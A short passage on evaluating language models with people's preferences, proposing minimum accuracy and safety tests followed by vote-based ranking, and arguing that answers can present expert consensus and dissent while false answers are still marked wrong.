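One compromise proposed in earlier research is "personalisation within bounds", which lets people adjust a model as long as it stays within limits set by their community. An evaluator could apply the same idea by excluding models that fail separate tests of accuracy and safety, then ranking the rest by people's votes. The votes could vary by group or by person without lowering the minimum standard. The limits should be narrow in scope, though, because a rule against all violent fiction, for example, would impose some people's taste on everyone else in the name of safety.

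A single answer can often accommodate different ideas of truth. An answer about a vaccine can give the expert consensus, link to the evidence, and cover what remains uncertain, what critics claim, and why most experts disagree. That would satisfy most people who want reliable sources and many who want to hear every side. It would not have satisfied the PRISM participant who asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. An evaluator can respect that person's wish for a different tone or more detail, but should still mark a false answer as wrong.
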